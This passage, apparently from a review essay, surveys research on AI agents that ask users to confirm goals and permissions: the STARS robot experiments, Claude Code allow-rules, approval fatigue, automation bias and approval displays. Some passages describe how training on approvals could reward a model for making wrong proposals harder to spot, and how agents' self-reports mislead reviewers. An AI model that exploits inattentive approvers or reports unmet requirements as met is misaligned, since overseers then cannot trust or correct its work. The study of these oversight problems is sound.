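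This also made GPT-4 look much more accurate. Schroeder and colleagues compared its labels with the people's using F1, a score from 0 to 1 that penalises both wrong and missing labels. GPT-4 scored 0.47 against people who had worked alone and 0.79 against people who had seen its suggestions, although its labels were the same both times. The suggestions also changed the conclusions one would draw from the conversations. People working alone found only four excerpts in which somebody based a vaccination decision on data, while people with suggestions found 19.

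Li and colleagues looked for a similar effect and did not find one. After the interviews, their participants judged the new cases much as the people who had written descriptions did. The two results are compatible, because these participants judged the cases without a suggestion in front of them. A proposal may influence a person's answer to it without changing what they would later say on their own. But if an agent stores that answer, the influence on it is enough to cause a mistake.

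The effect may be weaker in a kitchen. The labels in Schroeder and colleagues' study are open to interpretation, and the participants had no personal connection to the conversations. Most people, by contrast, know where they keep their mugs. They may still have no firm view on whether granola belongs in the pantry or the cupboard, and then the agent's suggestion could determine their answer. The STARS experiments cannot show how often this would happen, because Kirk and colleagues fixed the correct destinations in advance.

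### One yes, many repetitions

When the user accepts a goal and the agent finds a way to reach it, the agent stores both permanently. Kirk and colleagues tested this by giving the agent each of three tasks a second time. Each time, it needed only a two-word instruction, such as "tidy kitchen", and completed the task without asking anything or calling the language model. Tidying the kitchen the first time had used about 138,000 tokens to and from the models.

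The same mechanism preserves mistakes. If the user wrongly accepts the dishwasher as the place for clean mugs, the agent will put clean mugs there every time it tidies the kitchen. It has no reason to ask again, since it records a careless yes the same way as a considered one.

Asking the user every time would not reduce the agent's average number of mistakes. Suppose the user's answer leads to the wrong goal 5% of the time and the robot puts the mug away 100 times. If the robot asks every time, it will make about five mistakes. If it asks only once, it has a 95% chance of making no mistakes and a 5% chance of making 100. The average is five either way, but the user answers one question instead of 100 if the robot asks only once.

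Whether the user can correct a stored goal matters more. A mistake that happens every morning is easier to notice than an occasional one, but without an undo, the user has no obvious way to fix it. If the user could change the goal after finding the mug in the dishwasher three times, the robot would make three mistakes instead of 100.

A correct yes can also become wrong later. The agent learned to put mugs from the dish rack in the cupboard because mugs in the rack are normally clean. If somebody leaves a dirty mug there, the agent will put it in the cupboard without asking, because it cannot tell dirty mugs from clean ones.

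### Standing permissions

Coding agents store approvals too, but as permissions instead of goals. Claude Code users can write an allow-rule, which lets the agent run certain commands without asking. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written such a rule for Bash, a program that runs typed commands, and that this share was growing by about one percentage point a week. It also reports that 62% of users had switched off permission checks at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for a Bash command.

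Many of these rules cover far more than the command that prompted them. Anthropic says that 5% allow any shell command, and another 43% have rules for interpreters such as Python, which are nearly equivalent. A user may allow every command beginning with "python" because of a harmless test, but the rule also allows programs the user has never seen, which could delete files or send them to another computer. By contrast, a yes to a STARS agent covers one kind of object in one kind of place, so a mistake affects only those objects.

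Anthropic no longer applies the broadest allow-rules by default. In August 2026, it began moving users to a mode in which an automated classifier, rather than the user, reviews each action. Claude Code still applies narrow allow-rules in this mode, but it ignores rules broad enough to let the agent run arbitrary code, because those commands would bypass the classifier. The ignored rules stay in the user's settings and take effect again if the user switches to another mode.

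People differ in how much they want to decide in advance. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 22% of respondents refused to give blanket permission and preferred to answer each time. Salerno and colleagues also cite an experiment in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions. Rules that the participants wrote blocked fewer overreaching actions than approving each action separately or having a model review the actions. They set most of their rules to "ask", which postponed the decision.

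Some research systems try to learn permissions from past answers, so that users don't have to write rules. Salerno and colleagues describe one called Hedwig, which derives guidelines from a developer's decisions and feedback and uses them to adjust when a coding agent asks for input. They warn against treating repeated approvals as a lasting preference, since people may click "allow" because of habit, fatigue or time pressure.

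Suppose a user who wants an action always approves it, while a user who doesn't want it still approves it 80% of the time because they aren't paying attention. If both are equally likely at first, one approval raises the probability that the user wants the action to only 56%. Ten approvals would raise it to 90% if the user's attention varied independently each time. If the same habit produced all ten, the probability would still be 56%, and an agent that treated them as independent evidence would be far too confident.

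### Training on approvals

STARS stores the user's answers but does not use them to train the language model. Developers could train a model on them by rewarding it for each proposal the user accepts. The model could then increase its reward either by proposing the right thing more often or by making wrong proposals harder to recognise.

Let *a* be the share of proposals that are right and *k* the catch rate, which is the share of wrong proposals that the user rejects. If the user accepts every right proposal, then

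approval rate = 1 − k(1 − a)

| Starting point | Approval rate | If 10 points more of the proposals are right | If the user catches 10 points fewer of the wrong ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% right, user catches 80% of errors | 68% | 76% | 72% |
| 60% right, user catches 30% of errors | 88% | 91% | 92% |

The model gains more from becoming more accurate when the user is attentive, but slightly more from becoming more convincing when the user is inattentive. This change occurs when the user's catch rate falls below the share of proposals that are wrong. The model can become more convincing without intending to deceive, because training strengthens whatever earned approval before.

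Schroeder and colleagues' labelling experiment provides some indirect evidence. GPT-4's score rose by 0.32 when the people judging the excerpts had seen its suggestions. A developer who trained a model on those approved labels would be rewarding it largely for its own interpretation of each label, including the parts that people working alone did not share.

Dai and colleagues instead trained Qwen3.5-9B on correctness, rewarding it for ranking the user's real task highly and slightly penalizing it for each turn of conversation. The share of shopping tasks it identified rose from 15% to 24%, while the share on which it was confidently wrong fell from 53% to 19%. This training was possible because the simulation supplied the right answer, which an agent in somebody's home would not have.

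Neither study trained a model on people's approvals, so the problem is plausible, but the studies don't show how often it would occur. A developer could check for it by occasionally asking users to state a goal before they see the agent's proposal, much as Schroeder and colleagues did with the people who worked without suggestions. If users accept many goals they would not have stated themselves, the approval rate is a poor measure of whether the agent is right.

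## How much user effort confirmation saves

The main argument for confirmation is that answering yes or no takes the user less effort than giving an instruction. Kirk and colleagues tested this by having a simulated robot learn three tasks with STARS and with the older template-based prompting.

### The STARS experiment

The one-armed robot had to tidy a kitchen with 35 objects, put away 15 groceries from bags on the floor, and clear 12 objects off an office desk. Both systems used GPT-3 to generate goals, and STARS also used GPT-4 to choose among the vetted ones. The experiment had a single user with fixed preferences. Kirk and colleagues measured completion by counting how many objects were in the right place and how many doors and drawers were closed at the end.

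Each cell in the table gives the result for template-based prompting, then the result for STARS.

| Measure | Kitchen | Groceries | Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed without a user | 52.5% → 77.5% | 66.7% → 94.4% | 35.7% → 92.9% |
| Completed with a user | 100% → 100% | 100% → 100% | 100% → 100% |
| Words from the user | 403 → 127 | 92 → 44 | 184 → 60 |
| Proposals the user accepted | 33% → 69% | 62% → 94% | 18% → 73% |
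| Tokens to and from the models, with a user | 42,469 → 138,096 | 18,689 → 64,501 | 11,662 → 77,722 |

STARS cut the user's words by 52% to 68%. The results with a user come from one run per system and task. Kirk and colleagues repeated only the version of STARS without a user, which they ran ten times per task. Its completion rate had a standard deviation of about two percentage points.

The user in the experiment rejected every wrong goal and described the right one when the agent ran out of proposals, so both systems were bound to reach 100% completion. These rates therefore don't show that real users would catch every mistake.

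### Which steps helped, and what they cost

Kirk and colleagues also tested partial versions of STARS without a user. Compared with template-based prompting, the broad search alone left task completion unchanged for the groceries, lowered it slightly in the kitchen, and lowered it by 14 points in the office. The gains came from vetting and, except in the kitchen, from having GPT-4 choose among the vetted goals.

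These results show which steps gave the robot better goals, but not how much user effort each step saved, because none of the partial versions involved a user.

Vetting also used the most tokens of any step. In the kitchen without a user, the search added about 15,000 tokens to the 41,000 that template-based prompting used. Vetting added another 69,000, and GPT-4's choices added 14,000. With a user, 97% of the tokens were in prompts, since the agent resends the worked examples for each new branch of the search.

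In the kitchen, STARS used about 350 extra tokens for every word it saved the user. The agent uses these extra tokens only while learning a task. Kirk and colleagues do not report how long the user had to wait for each proposal, which could matter more to the user than the price of the tokens.

### Much less writing, slightly less judging

The word totals combine different kinds of work. Every version of the experiment required the user to name the task and its subtasks and to confirm when they were finished, which took 76 words in the kitchen task and 28 in each of the others. The rest were goal descriptions or one-word answers. Kirk and colleagues count instructions and yes-or-no answers separately, so subtracting the fixed words and the yes-or-no answers from each total gives the number of words spent describing goals.

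| With a user | Kitchen | Groceries | Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words beyond the fixed minimum | 327 → 51 | 64 → 16 | 156 → 32 |
| Goals the user described | 14 → 0 | 2 → 0 | 7 → 1 |
| Words in those descriptions | 263 → 0 | 43 → 0 | 128 → 17 |
| Yes-or-no answers | 64 → 51 | 21 → 16 | 28 → 15 |
| Answers that were no | 43 → 16 | 8 → 1 | 23 → 4 |
| Answers that were yes | 21 → 35 | 13 → 15 | 5 → 11 |

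STARS cut the number of goal descriptions the user had to write across the three tasks from 23 to one. But the user still had to judge 82 proposals, down 27% from 113. In the kitchen, the reduction was only 20%.

With STARS, the user also rejected fewer proposals (21, down from 74) and accepted more (61, up from 39). The agent keeps every goal the user accepts, so more of what it learns depends on the user judging proposals correctly, and less on the user's own words.

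How much effort this saves depends on how long it takes to describe a goal compared with judging one. If a description takes *r* times as long as a judgement, then

effort = number of judgements + *r* × number of descriptions

For the kitchen, this gives 64 + 14*r* with template-based prompting and 51 with STARS.

| Time to describe a goal | Saving, kitchen | Saving, groceries | Saving, office |
|---|---|---|---|
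| The same as one judgement | 35% | 30% | 54% |
| 3.4 times as long | 54% | 42% | 64% |
| 10 times as long | 75% | 61% | 74% |

The middle row uses the ratio between the median answer times for open and yes-or-no questions in Kwon and colleagues' robot study. The last row may be more accurate for someone typing, because the descriptions in the STARS experiment averaged about 19 words, which would take nearly half a minute to type at 40 words a minute.

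The calculation assumes that a judgement takes the same amount of time in both systems. It probably takes less time with STARS, because the user no longer has to work out whether the robot can carry out the goal. If so, the table understates the saving, but the experiment did not measure this.

### Confirmation compared with instruction

Both systems in the experiment used confirmation, so the results do not show how much effort STARS saves compared with instruction alone. The group's earlier kitchen study, which had 30 objects, provides some evidence. When Kirk and colleagues added template-based prompting to a robot that already planned its own actions, the user's words fell from 603 to 360, but the number of instructions rose from 40 to 70, 43 of which were yes-or-no answers.

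Apart from the 14 instructions that introduced the task, the user described 13 goals and judged 43 proposals, compared with 26 descriptions without the language model. The user wrote half as many descriptions but gave more than twice as many responses in total. By the formula above, confirmation saved effort only if describing a goal took more than 3.3 times as long as judging a proposal. With Kwon and colleagues' times, the two methods would have required almost equal effort.

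STARS would probably take less user effort than instruction alone. At the earlier study's rate of 26 descriptions for 30 objects, instruction alone would take about 30 descriptions for the 35 objects in the newer kitchen. STARS needed 51 judgements and no descriptions, so it would save effort if a description took more than 1.7 times as long as a judgement. This estimate is rough because nobody ran instruction alone in the newer kitchen.

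### Reading and checking time

Kirk and colleagues write that user effort "cannot be measured directly" and estimate it from the number of interactions, the number of words and the share of proposals accepted, none of which includes reading. The question about the mug in the dish rack is 22 words long. If the other questions were about as long, the kitchen user read about 1,100 words with STARS to write 51, and read about 1,400 with template-based prompting.

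In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) timed 180 people using an AI assistant for everyday decisions, such as choosing earbuds or planning a trip. Half first answered two questions about their preferences, each with two options. Everyone then read a recommendation of about 200 words and decided whether to use it unchanged.

The people who had answered questions spent an average of 55 seconds reading the recommendation, compared with 81 seconds for the others. They then spent 60 seconds instead of 81 on the page where they accepted it or asked for changes. These times exclude answering the two questions. The combined saving was about 46 seconds, so the questions saved time overall only if they took less than about 23 seconds each on average.

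People saved some of this time by skipping checks they should have made. Two of the three recommendations each person received broke a stated requirement, such as having a lock installed within a week. People who had answered questions accepted 52% of these faulty recommendations unchanged, compared with 39% for the others. They also accepted more of the correct ones (76% compared with 61%), which makes sense because the assistant had tailored the recommendations to their answers. A shorter review can therefore mean either that there is less to correct or that people are checking less carefully.

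Zheng and colleagues' study shows that a measure of effort should also count the mistakes people let through. It doesn't show how long confirming a goal takes, because their assistant asked about preferences before it made a recommendation, whereas a STARS user judges a finished goal.

### What newer models could change

Nobody appears to have repeated the STARS comparison with newer models or real users. *Using Natural Language for Human-Robot Collaboration in the Real World* (2025) cites the STARS group's work and describes an agent built on Soar, the software framework the STARS agent also uses. But it reports that little had yet been done to integrate a language model with its agent.

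A better model could save only limited effort within the same design. The agent asks about every new kind of object, so the three tasks require at least 62 judgements even if every first proposal is right. STARS needed 82 judgements and one description. To save much more, an agent would have to ask about several objects at once or decide for itself when to ask.

Recent benchmarks measure how well agents make that decision. In *Ask Less, Ask Better*, Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on customer-service and shopping tasks and measured how much effort their questions demanded of the user. Each question adds one unit of effort, plus up to one more if it is hard to read and up to one more if it is avoidable. A question is avoidable if the user has already answered it, if the agent could settle it by looking something up, or if it makes no difference to the task.

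To check the measure, two annotators compared 120 pairs of conversations. When one conversation had more questions, the annotators found it more tiring overall in only 62.5% of their judgements. When both had the same number, they found the one with less worthwhile questions more tiring in 73.6% of judgements. Question length predicted this barely better than chance, at 56.7%. The annotators only read the conversations, so they may not have felt the same burden as someone answering the questions.

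If this holds for robots, the drop from 64 to 51 questions in the STARS kitchen understates the benefit. Vetting removes questions about goals the robot cannot carry out, which are avoidable because the agent could have tested those goals itself.

Zhang and colleagues also limited how many questions the agents could ask. Without a limit, the agents asked an average of 2.84 per session. A limit of one question reduced the demand on users' attention by 73% and kept 86% of the task score, while a limit of three reduced it by 36% and kept 94%. Agents that asked nothing already earned much of that score, though. Of the points that asking added, a limit of one kept only 49% and a limit of three kept 80%.

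The benefit of each question also varied greatly between models. On telephone-support tasks, GPT-4.1 asked 5.7 questions per session and scored 5.5 points higher than without asking, while GPT-6 Astra asked 1.6 and scored 31.9 points higher.

Asking more questions did not reliably lead to more success on another benchmark, *AppWorld-UL* (Chen, Trivedi and colleagues, 2026). Its 516 tasks in simulated apps require the agent to ask for a missing detail, report that a request is impossible, or get approval before acting. The best agent, which used Claude Opus 4.7, succeeded on 48.6% of tasks. GPT-5.5 succeeded on 41.8%, but on 78.1% when it received all the user's answers at the start, so much of the difficulty came from consulting the user. When the agents failed, they had asked only 37% to 40% of the necessary questions, and more than half of the questions they did ask were not required.

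An agent that asks little may be guessing. In *EA-Bench*, Xu, Wan and Zhao (2026) gave nine models office tasks with missing, distracting or contradictory information, and counted requests to the user separately from other actions. On the easier tasks with such flaws, 22.7% of the successful results depended on something the agent had not confirmed. In failed attempts, all nine models requested less information on average than the task needed. On the harder tasks, eight of the nine asked the user nothing. Counting the user's work would make these agents look efficient, even though they left the user with unconfirmed guesses.

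Making agents ask more questions does not always help. In *iPrefBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate phones, agents completed more tasks when they had a separate phase for clarifying questions, but a smaller share of their questions was necessary. In *PersonaCUABench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate computers, GPT-6 Astra took about six to thirteen more steps on average when researchers required it to ask at least one question per task, with no clear improvement in how much of the task it completed.

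Zhang et al., Chen et al., and Xu et al. all used GPT-5.5 to play the user in their main tests. A simulated user can provide the missing information, but it doesn't get tired or approve things without reading them. These benchmarks can therefore show which agents ask better questions, but not how much time a person would save.

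## Why users accept wrong candidates

A veto protects users only if they notice that a candidate is wrong. In a coding study with 1,053 paid professional testers, Anthropic measured how often people notice. As the testers worked, they approved or rejected permission requests from the company's coding agent. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it.

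This catch rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

The testers worked in an environment set up for the study, so they were not risking their own files. They knew someone was evaluating them, but not what the evaluation was about. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the fall from 17% to 5% compares different people. Testers who got through 50 requests may have clicked faster from the start. Anthropic published the study to support its decision to have the classifier review actions by default.

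Experts reviewing text have done better, but still missed most errors. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites a study in which physicians reviewed AI-drafted patient messages containing planted errors. The physicians caught between a quarter and a third of the objective errors, and about the same share of the omissions. The goal that puts the mug in the cupboard but omits the door has this kind of omission.

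### Plans and permission requests

In normal use, people reject only 3% of Claude Code's permission requests, compared with 39% of its plans, which Anthropic takes as a sign that many users approve requests without reading them. But a rejection rate also depends on how often the requests are wrong. If users reject only wrong requests, then

rejection rate = share of requests that are wrong × catch rate

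A 3% rejection rate could mean that 3% of requests are wrong and users catch them all, or that 22% are wrong and users catch 13.6% of them. Researchers can distinguish these cases by planting commands they know are wrong, but not from usage figures alone.

Plans may also be wrong more often than commands, or easier to judge. A plan describes in ordinary language what the agent intends to do, so users can compare it with what they wanted, whereas they have to work out what a command would do before they can judge it. Users may reject a safe plan because they prefer another approach.

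Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, give the example of a request to run "python3 setup.py", which looks routine even though the user is approving whatever code the file contains. They analysed 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files and found that user review had contributed to the problem in 105. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the request did not show what the command would do (some reports fell into both groups). People mostly publish such reports when something has gone wrong, so the figures do not measure how often approval fails in general.

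Permission requests are also far more frequent. Anthropic estimates that they require dozens or hundreds of decisions a day, often in the middle of other work. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks switched off. The figures don't show how much of the gap between 3% and 39% comes from frequency and how much from content.

A goal in STARS resembles a plan in content, because the user can judge "the mug is in the cupboard" without knowing how the robot will move. But goals come up for review often, more like permission requests than plans. The user had to judge 51 goals to get one kitchen tidied.

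### Reviewers who approve more over time

Approval can also become more common over months. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, studied 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code that AI agents had submitted to public software projects in 2025. They divided each person's reviews, in order, into ten equal parts and compared the parts across all reviewers.

| Measure | First tenth of reviews | Last tenth of reviews |
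|---|---|---|
| Approved | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Asked for changes | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Comments on specific lines, per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |

Comments fell by 22%. Between the first and second halves of their own reviews, 52% of reviewers became more likely to approve, 28% became less likely, and the rest did not change.

The reviewers may have learned that the code was good. The agents received updates during the period, and a reviewer who finds fewer faults should approve more and comment less. Yu and colleagues looked for signs of this in several ways.

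The submissions did not get smaller, so the later ones were probably not easier to review, though they could still have been better. A reviewer's own experience predicted approval, and the date added almost nothing to the prediction. This counts against a general improvement in the code, which should have raised approvals for all reviewers at the same time. But reviewers who also assign work to the agents could have learned to give better instructions, so the code they reviewed could have improved as they gained experience.

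In the same projects, approval of agents' code rose from 30.7% in January to 41.7% in July, while approval of code written by people fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June, so the reviewers did not become more lenient in general. They apparently came to trust agents in particular, but we cannot tell from these figures whether the agents deserved that trust.

Yu and colleagues favour habituation, mainly because of how the number of comments changed. Reviewers whose approval rate rose by more than ten points left about half a comment less per review than before, while those with steady approval rates left about as many. They argue that reviewers with well-founded trust would have kept inspecting the code just as closely. However, comments show the problems a reviewer found, not the effort spent looking, so someone who carefully reads faultless code would also have nothing to write.

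The median time between submission and review rose from 3.9 hours to 13.5, but most of that was probably waiting. Counting the defects in the code that reviewers approved would settle the question, but Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they had no direct measure of quality.

### Habit and deference

Habituation means that people respond less to something the more often they encounter it. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, cite earlier research showing that people accept consent dialogs that look like familiar boilerplate without much thought. The falling catch rate in Anthropic's study fits this pattern, since each harmless request makes the next one look more routine.

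Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation and disregard evidence against it. It can appear after only brief use of a system. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists assessed 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were right, to make the system seem credible, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the accuracy of inexperienced radiologists fell from 79.7% to 19.8%, and that of very experienced ones from 82.3% to 45.5%. Experts can therefore accept wrong suggestions even when errors are common.

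*Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* cites research in which people monitoring an automated system detected more failures when it was less reliable, but still fewer than when they did the task by hand.

Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, tested whether it matters that a suggestion comes from a machine. They gave 1,339 teachers in Greece a student's exercise with a wrong score of 5 out of 10. The teachers also saw which answers were correct, so they could work out the fair score. It was 8 for some exercises and 2 for others. Half the teachers read that the 5 came from a colleague, and half that it came from an AI system.

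When the fair score was 8, teachers' own grades were on average 1.39 points away from it if they thought a colleague had suggested the 5, and 1.59 points away if they thought an AI system had. Statistical adjustment increased this difference from 0.20 to 0.30 points. When the fair score was 2, the supposed source made no clear difference. Teachers therefore deferred more to AI than to a colleague only when the suggestion was too harsh. Their grades also fell well short of the fair score when they believed the 5 came from a colleague, so deference to AI explains only part of the error.

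### Errors that are rarely there

People are more likely to miss something when it rarely appears. Researchers call this the prevalence effect and have studied it mostly in visual search. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites a simulated baggage-screening experiment in which the miss rate quadrupled when the share of bags containing a target fell from 50% to 1%. Trained radiologists and airport security officers show the same effect. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. Players spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

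Judging a proposal is more like examining a single blood cell than searching a cluttered image. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) analysed data from an experiment in which 57 students looked at one cell at a time and decided whether it was cancerous. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, the students missed an average of 51.1% of the cancerous ones, even though the researchers had told them the proportion.

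When Epping and colleagues took the majority verdict of seven students on each cell, the miss rate rose further. A majority vote strengthens whichever answer is more common, so it helps only if each person is right more than half the time.

The same arithmetic applies to approving commands. If three people each independently catch 13.6% of dangerous commands, they will catch only 5% by majority vote, but 36% if any one of them can block a command. The second rule also blocks more harmless commands, and in practice reviewers tend to miss the same errors, so the actual rate would be lower than 36%.

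Research on AI advice suggests that people respond to how many errors they see. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues had 577 people draw diagrams using an AI system with an error rate of 10%, 30% or 50%. People used the system less when they saw more errors. This finding is about reliance, not how many errors people caught. Hossain and colleagues did not vary how often violations occurred in their study of agent approval, and they recommend that future studies do so.

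Checking less can also be sensible. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) considers a reviewer who needs 27 minutes to check a financial brief, when a missed error wastes ten hours. Checking every brief saves time only if more than 27/600, or 4.5%, of briefs contain an error. In the paper's test, an AI reviewer checked more when it learned that errors were more common, though not exactly as the rule predicts. The paper provides no direct evidence about people.

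If a permission request takes 30 seconds to check and the user could also lose ten hours by approving a wrong one, checking saves as much time as it takes when one request in 1,200 is wrong, assuming that the check always works. Approving without reading could therefore be reasonable if errors are rarer than that. But users don't usually know the error rate, and they can lose much more than ten hours if files are deleted without a backup.

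### How better vetting affects the user

Better vetting makes wrong candidates rarer, so it may also make users worse at catching those that remain. In the STARS experiment, only about 6% of the proposals for the groceries were wrong. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, untrained people can miss 40% or more of targets that appear 10% of the time or less. The STARS experiment could not show this effect, because its user rejected every wrong goal by design.

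The table shows uncaught errors, meaning wrong candidates that pass vetting and that the user accepts, as a share of all candidates the user sees.

| Wrong candidates among those the user sees | User catches 70% | User catches 40% | User catches 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 6% | 12% | 18% |
| 10% | 3% | 6% | 9% |
| 5% | 1.5% | 3% | 4.5% |
| 1% | 0.3% | 0.6% | 0.9% |

Suppose 20% of candidates are wrong and the user catches 70% of them. Then 6% of all candidates are uncaught errors. If better vetting halves the share of wrong candidates but the user's catch rate drops to 40%, uncaught errors stay at 6%. If the catch rate drops to 10%, they rise to 9%, which is worse than before the vetting improved. But if vetting reduces wrong candidates to 5%, there will be fewer uncaught errors than the original 6% even if the user approves everything.

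Vetting is therefore certain to help when it leaves fewer wrong candidates than used to get past both checks. The baggage experiment suggests that it would often help even when it leaves more than that. Targets became 50 times rarer while the miss rate quadrupled, so missed targets per bag fell by 92%.

However, the user contributes less. If 1% of candidates are wrong and the user catches 10% of those, they stop one error per 1,000 questions on average. They may also assume that the agent has checked things it cannot check, such as whether the mug is clean.

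The remaining errors may also be harder to recognise. Zhou and colleagues found that language models had more trouble recognising errors in the work of stronger generators. If people have the same difficulty, they could catch a smaller share of errors for this reason, as well as because errors are rare.

### When a rejection means more work

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) tested whether people overlook more errors when correcting them takes effort. They asked 2,784 people to check greenhouse-gas figures that an AI system had supposedly extracted from company reports. Some participants only had to flag a wrong figure, while others also had to type the right one. Those who had to type made fewer corrections and accepted more wrong figures.

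A bonus for accuracy had no consistent effect. The best predictor of performance was participants' attitude to AI, measured a week earlier. Sceptical participants caught more errors than those who favoured automation. In the published version of the study, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2026) add that it made no meaningful difference whether the AI's first suggestions were right or wrong, so early correct suggestions did not make people careless, at least in this task.

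In STARS, rejecting a proposal creates more work for the user only when it is the last one, because the user then has to type a description. Beck and colleagues' result suggests that users would be least critical of the last proposals, which the language model ranked lowest. A fallback that takes less work would make these proposals easier to reject.

Showing an alternative next to the first choice may not be enough to expose an error. In a test reported in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people saw a model's two most likely answers to questions it was unsure about. Their accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points on the 46 questions the model had answered correctly. On the 76 it had answered wrongly, accuracy rose by 5.3 points, which could have been due to chance, even though the second answer might sometimes have been right.

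### What an approval prompt should show

Sometimes users cannot catch an error because the prompt does not contain the information they need. Hossain and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to send an auditor only the summary totals of some invoices. The agent later asks for permission to send the auditor a file. The user has approved the recipient, and the file name looks ordinary, but the file contains the individual invoice rows, which the final request does not show.

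To find out what would help, Hossain and colleagues asked 80 volunteers to approve or reject an agent's proposed actions using one of four displays. Twenty volunteers used each display, and each volunteer made 12 decisions, for a total of 960 across the study. Half of the proposed actions violated the user's instructions.

| What the display showed | Unsafe actions approved | Legitimate actions approved | Median time |
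|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Also the user's instructions and a full log of the agent's steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around a statement of the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

In the invoice example, the last display would show that the agent had built the attachment from raw invoice rows and was about to send it to the auditor. It would not show whether this broke the rules, but it would link to the recorded steps that the description was based on.

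Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. It is uncertain whether stating the consequence works better than showing the full log. After statistical adjustment, stating the consequence reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the full log, but the 95% credible interval runs from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. When a violation depended on a chain of several earlier steps, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe actions with either display.

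The stated consequence was quicker to judge than the log, but it took twice as long as the short description. Participants also found both fuller displays much more demanding. That effort is easier to justify when half the actions are unsafe, as in the study. Suppose instead that only one action in 1,000 were unsafe and people otherwise behaved the same way. Based on the median times, replacing the short description with the stated consequence would add 4.7 hours to 1,000 decisions. It would prevent 0.3 unsafe approvals and cause nearly 60 more rejections of legitimate actions. The prevalence effect would probably make the benefit even smaller.

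The result also depends on the statement being correct, as it always was in the study. In a separate test, the software that would produce these statements missed 7 of 120 violations and could not reach a verdict on 6 more. Hossain and colleagues warn that a confident but wrong summary could cause the automation bias that the display is supposed to prevent. They have not yet tested whether people would notice that such a summary was wrong.

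### Faster reviews and false confidence

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes a display that made people faster and more confident but did not help them catch more errors. The researchers first watched 12 employees of a technology company use Magentic-UI, an agent that browses the web and shows a record of its steps. One task was to calculate how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. In ten of the twelve attempts, the participant and the agent reached the wrong answer. Participants found the record long and repetitive, and missed small errors that changed the result.

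The researchers then designed a display that lists the task's requirements, marks each one as met, unknown or contradicted, and states the agent's assumptions. Users can click on an item to see the evidence for it. Another 12 employees each judged eight results, half of them wrong, using the old display for four and the new one for the other four.

| Measure | Old display | New display |
|---|---|---|
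| Judgements that were correct | 73% | 77% |
| Average time when participants found an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when participants accepted a wrong result (out of 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' averages imply that participants missed 11 of the 24 wrong results with each display. Accuracy rose slightly with the new display only because participants rejected no correct results, compared with two with the old display. These differences are uncertain because the study had so few participants, but the new display clearly did not stop them from missing errors.

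Users probably accepted wrong candidates partly because the marks were based on the agent's own account of its work. If the agent wrongly reported that it had met a requirement, the display showed a tick. Participants who accepted wrong results often said they did so because the agent's process seemed reasonable. In an earlier comparison of three summaries, people found the fewest errors with a flowchart, which focused most on the process.

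Hossain and colleagues based their statements on an independent record of what the agent had done. Zhong and colleagues go further and show the user the effects of the agent's commands instead of the commands themselves. In their system, the agent works on files freely, but its changes become permanent only after the user has reviewed a list of what it modified, deleted or renamed. The agent must still ask the user before it reads sensitive files, because reading can't be undone. On 112 routine tasks, the agent completed as many as it did with the usual prompts and needed less input from the user.

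Warning users about errors can help a little. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, a set of experiments on simulated medical decisions, people followed fewer wrong suggestions when the researchers emphasised how often the AI was wrong rather than how often it was right. A vetting agent could likewise emphasise how often its candidates have been wrong.

### Planting known errors

Researchers have tried many ways to reduce the prevalence effect, mostly without success. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists several that failed, including making people wait before they answer and showing them which parts of an image they had not looked at. Making targets less rare was more successful.

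In their first experiment, students looked for a letter T among Ls in 250 displays, 10% of which contained one. The researchers added 50 displays and told the students after each one whether it had contained a T. For about half the students, the added displays were scattered among the others and all contained a T, which raised the share of displays with a T to 25%. The other students saw the added displays in a single block halfway through, and half of those displays contained a T. Both groups found more of the Ts in the original displays and raised no more false alarms. Later experiments suggested that the added displays helped because they made targets seem more common, and that feedback alone did not explain the improvement.

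Airport screening systems already do something similar by projecting fictitious weapons into X-ray images of real luggage, mainly to train staff and monitor their performance. Epping and colleagues also tested the idea on a platform where people label medical images. When they raised the share of cancerous cells from 20% to 50% among the images that came with feedback, but kept it at 20% among the unlabelled images, people missed fewer of the cancerous cells in the unlabelled images.

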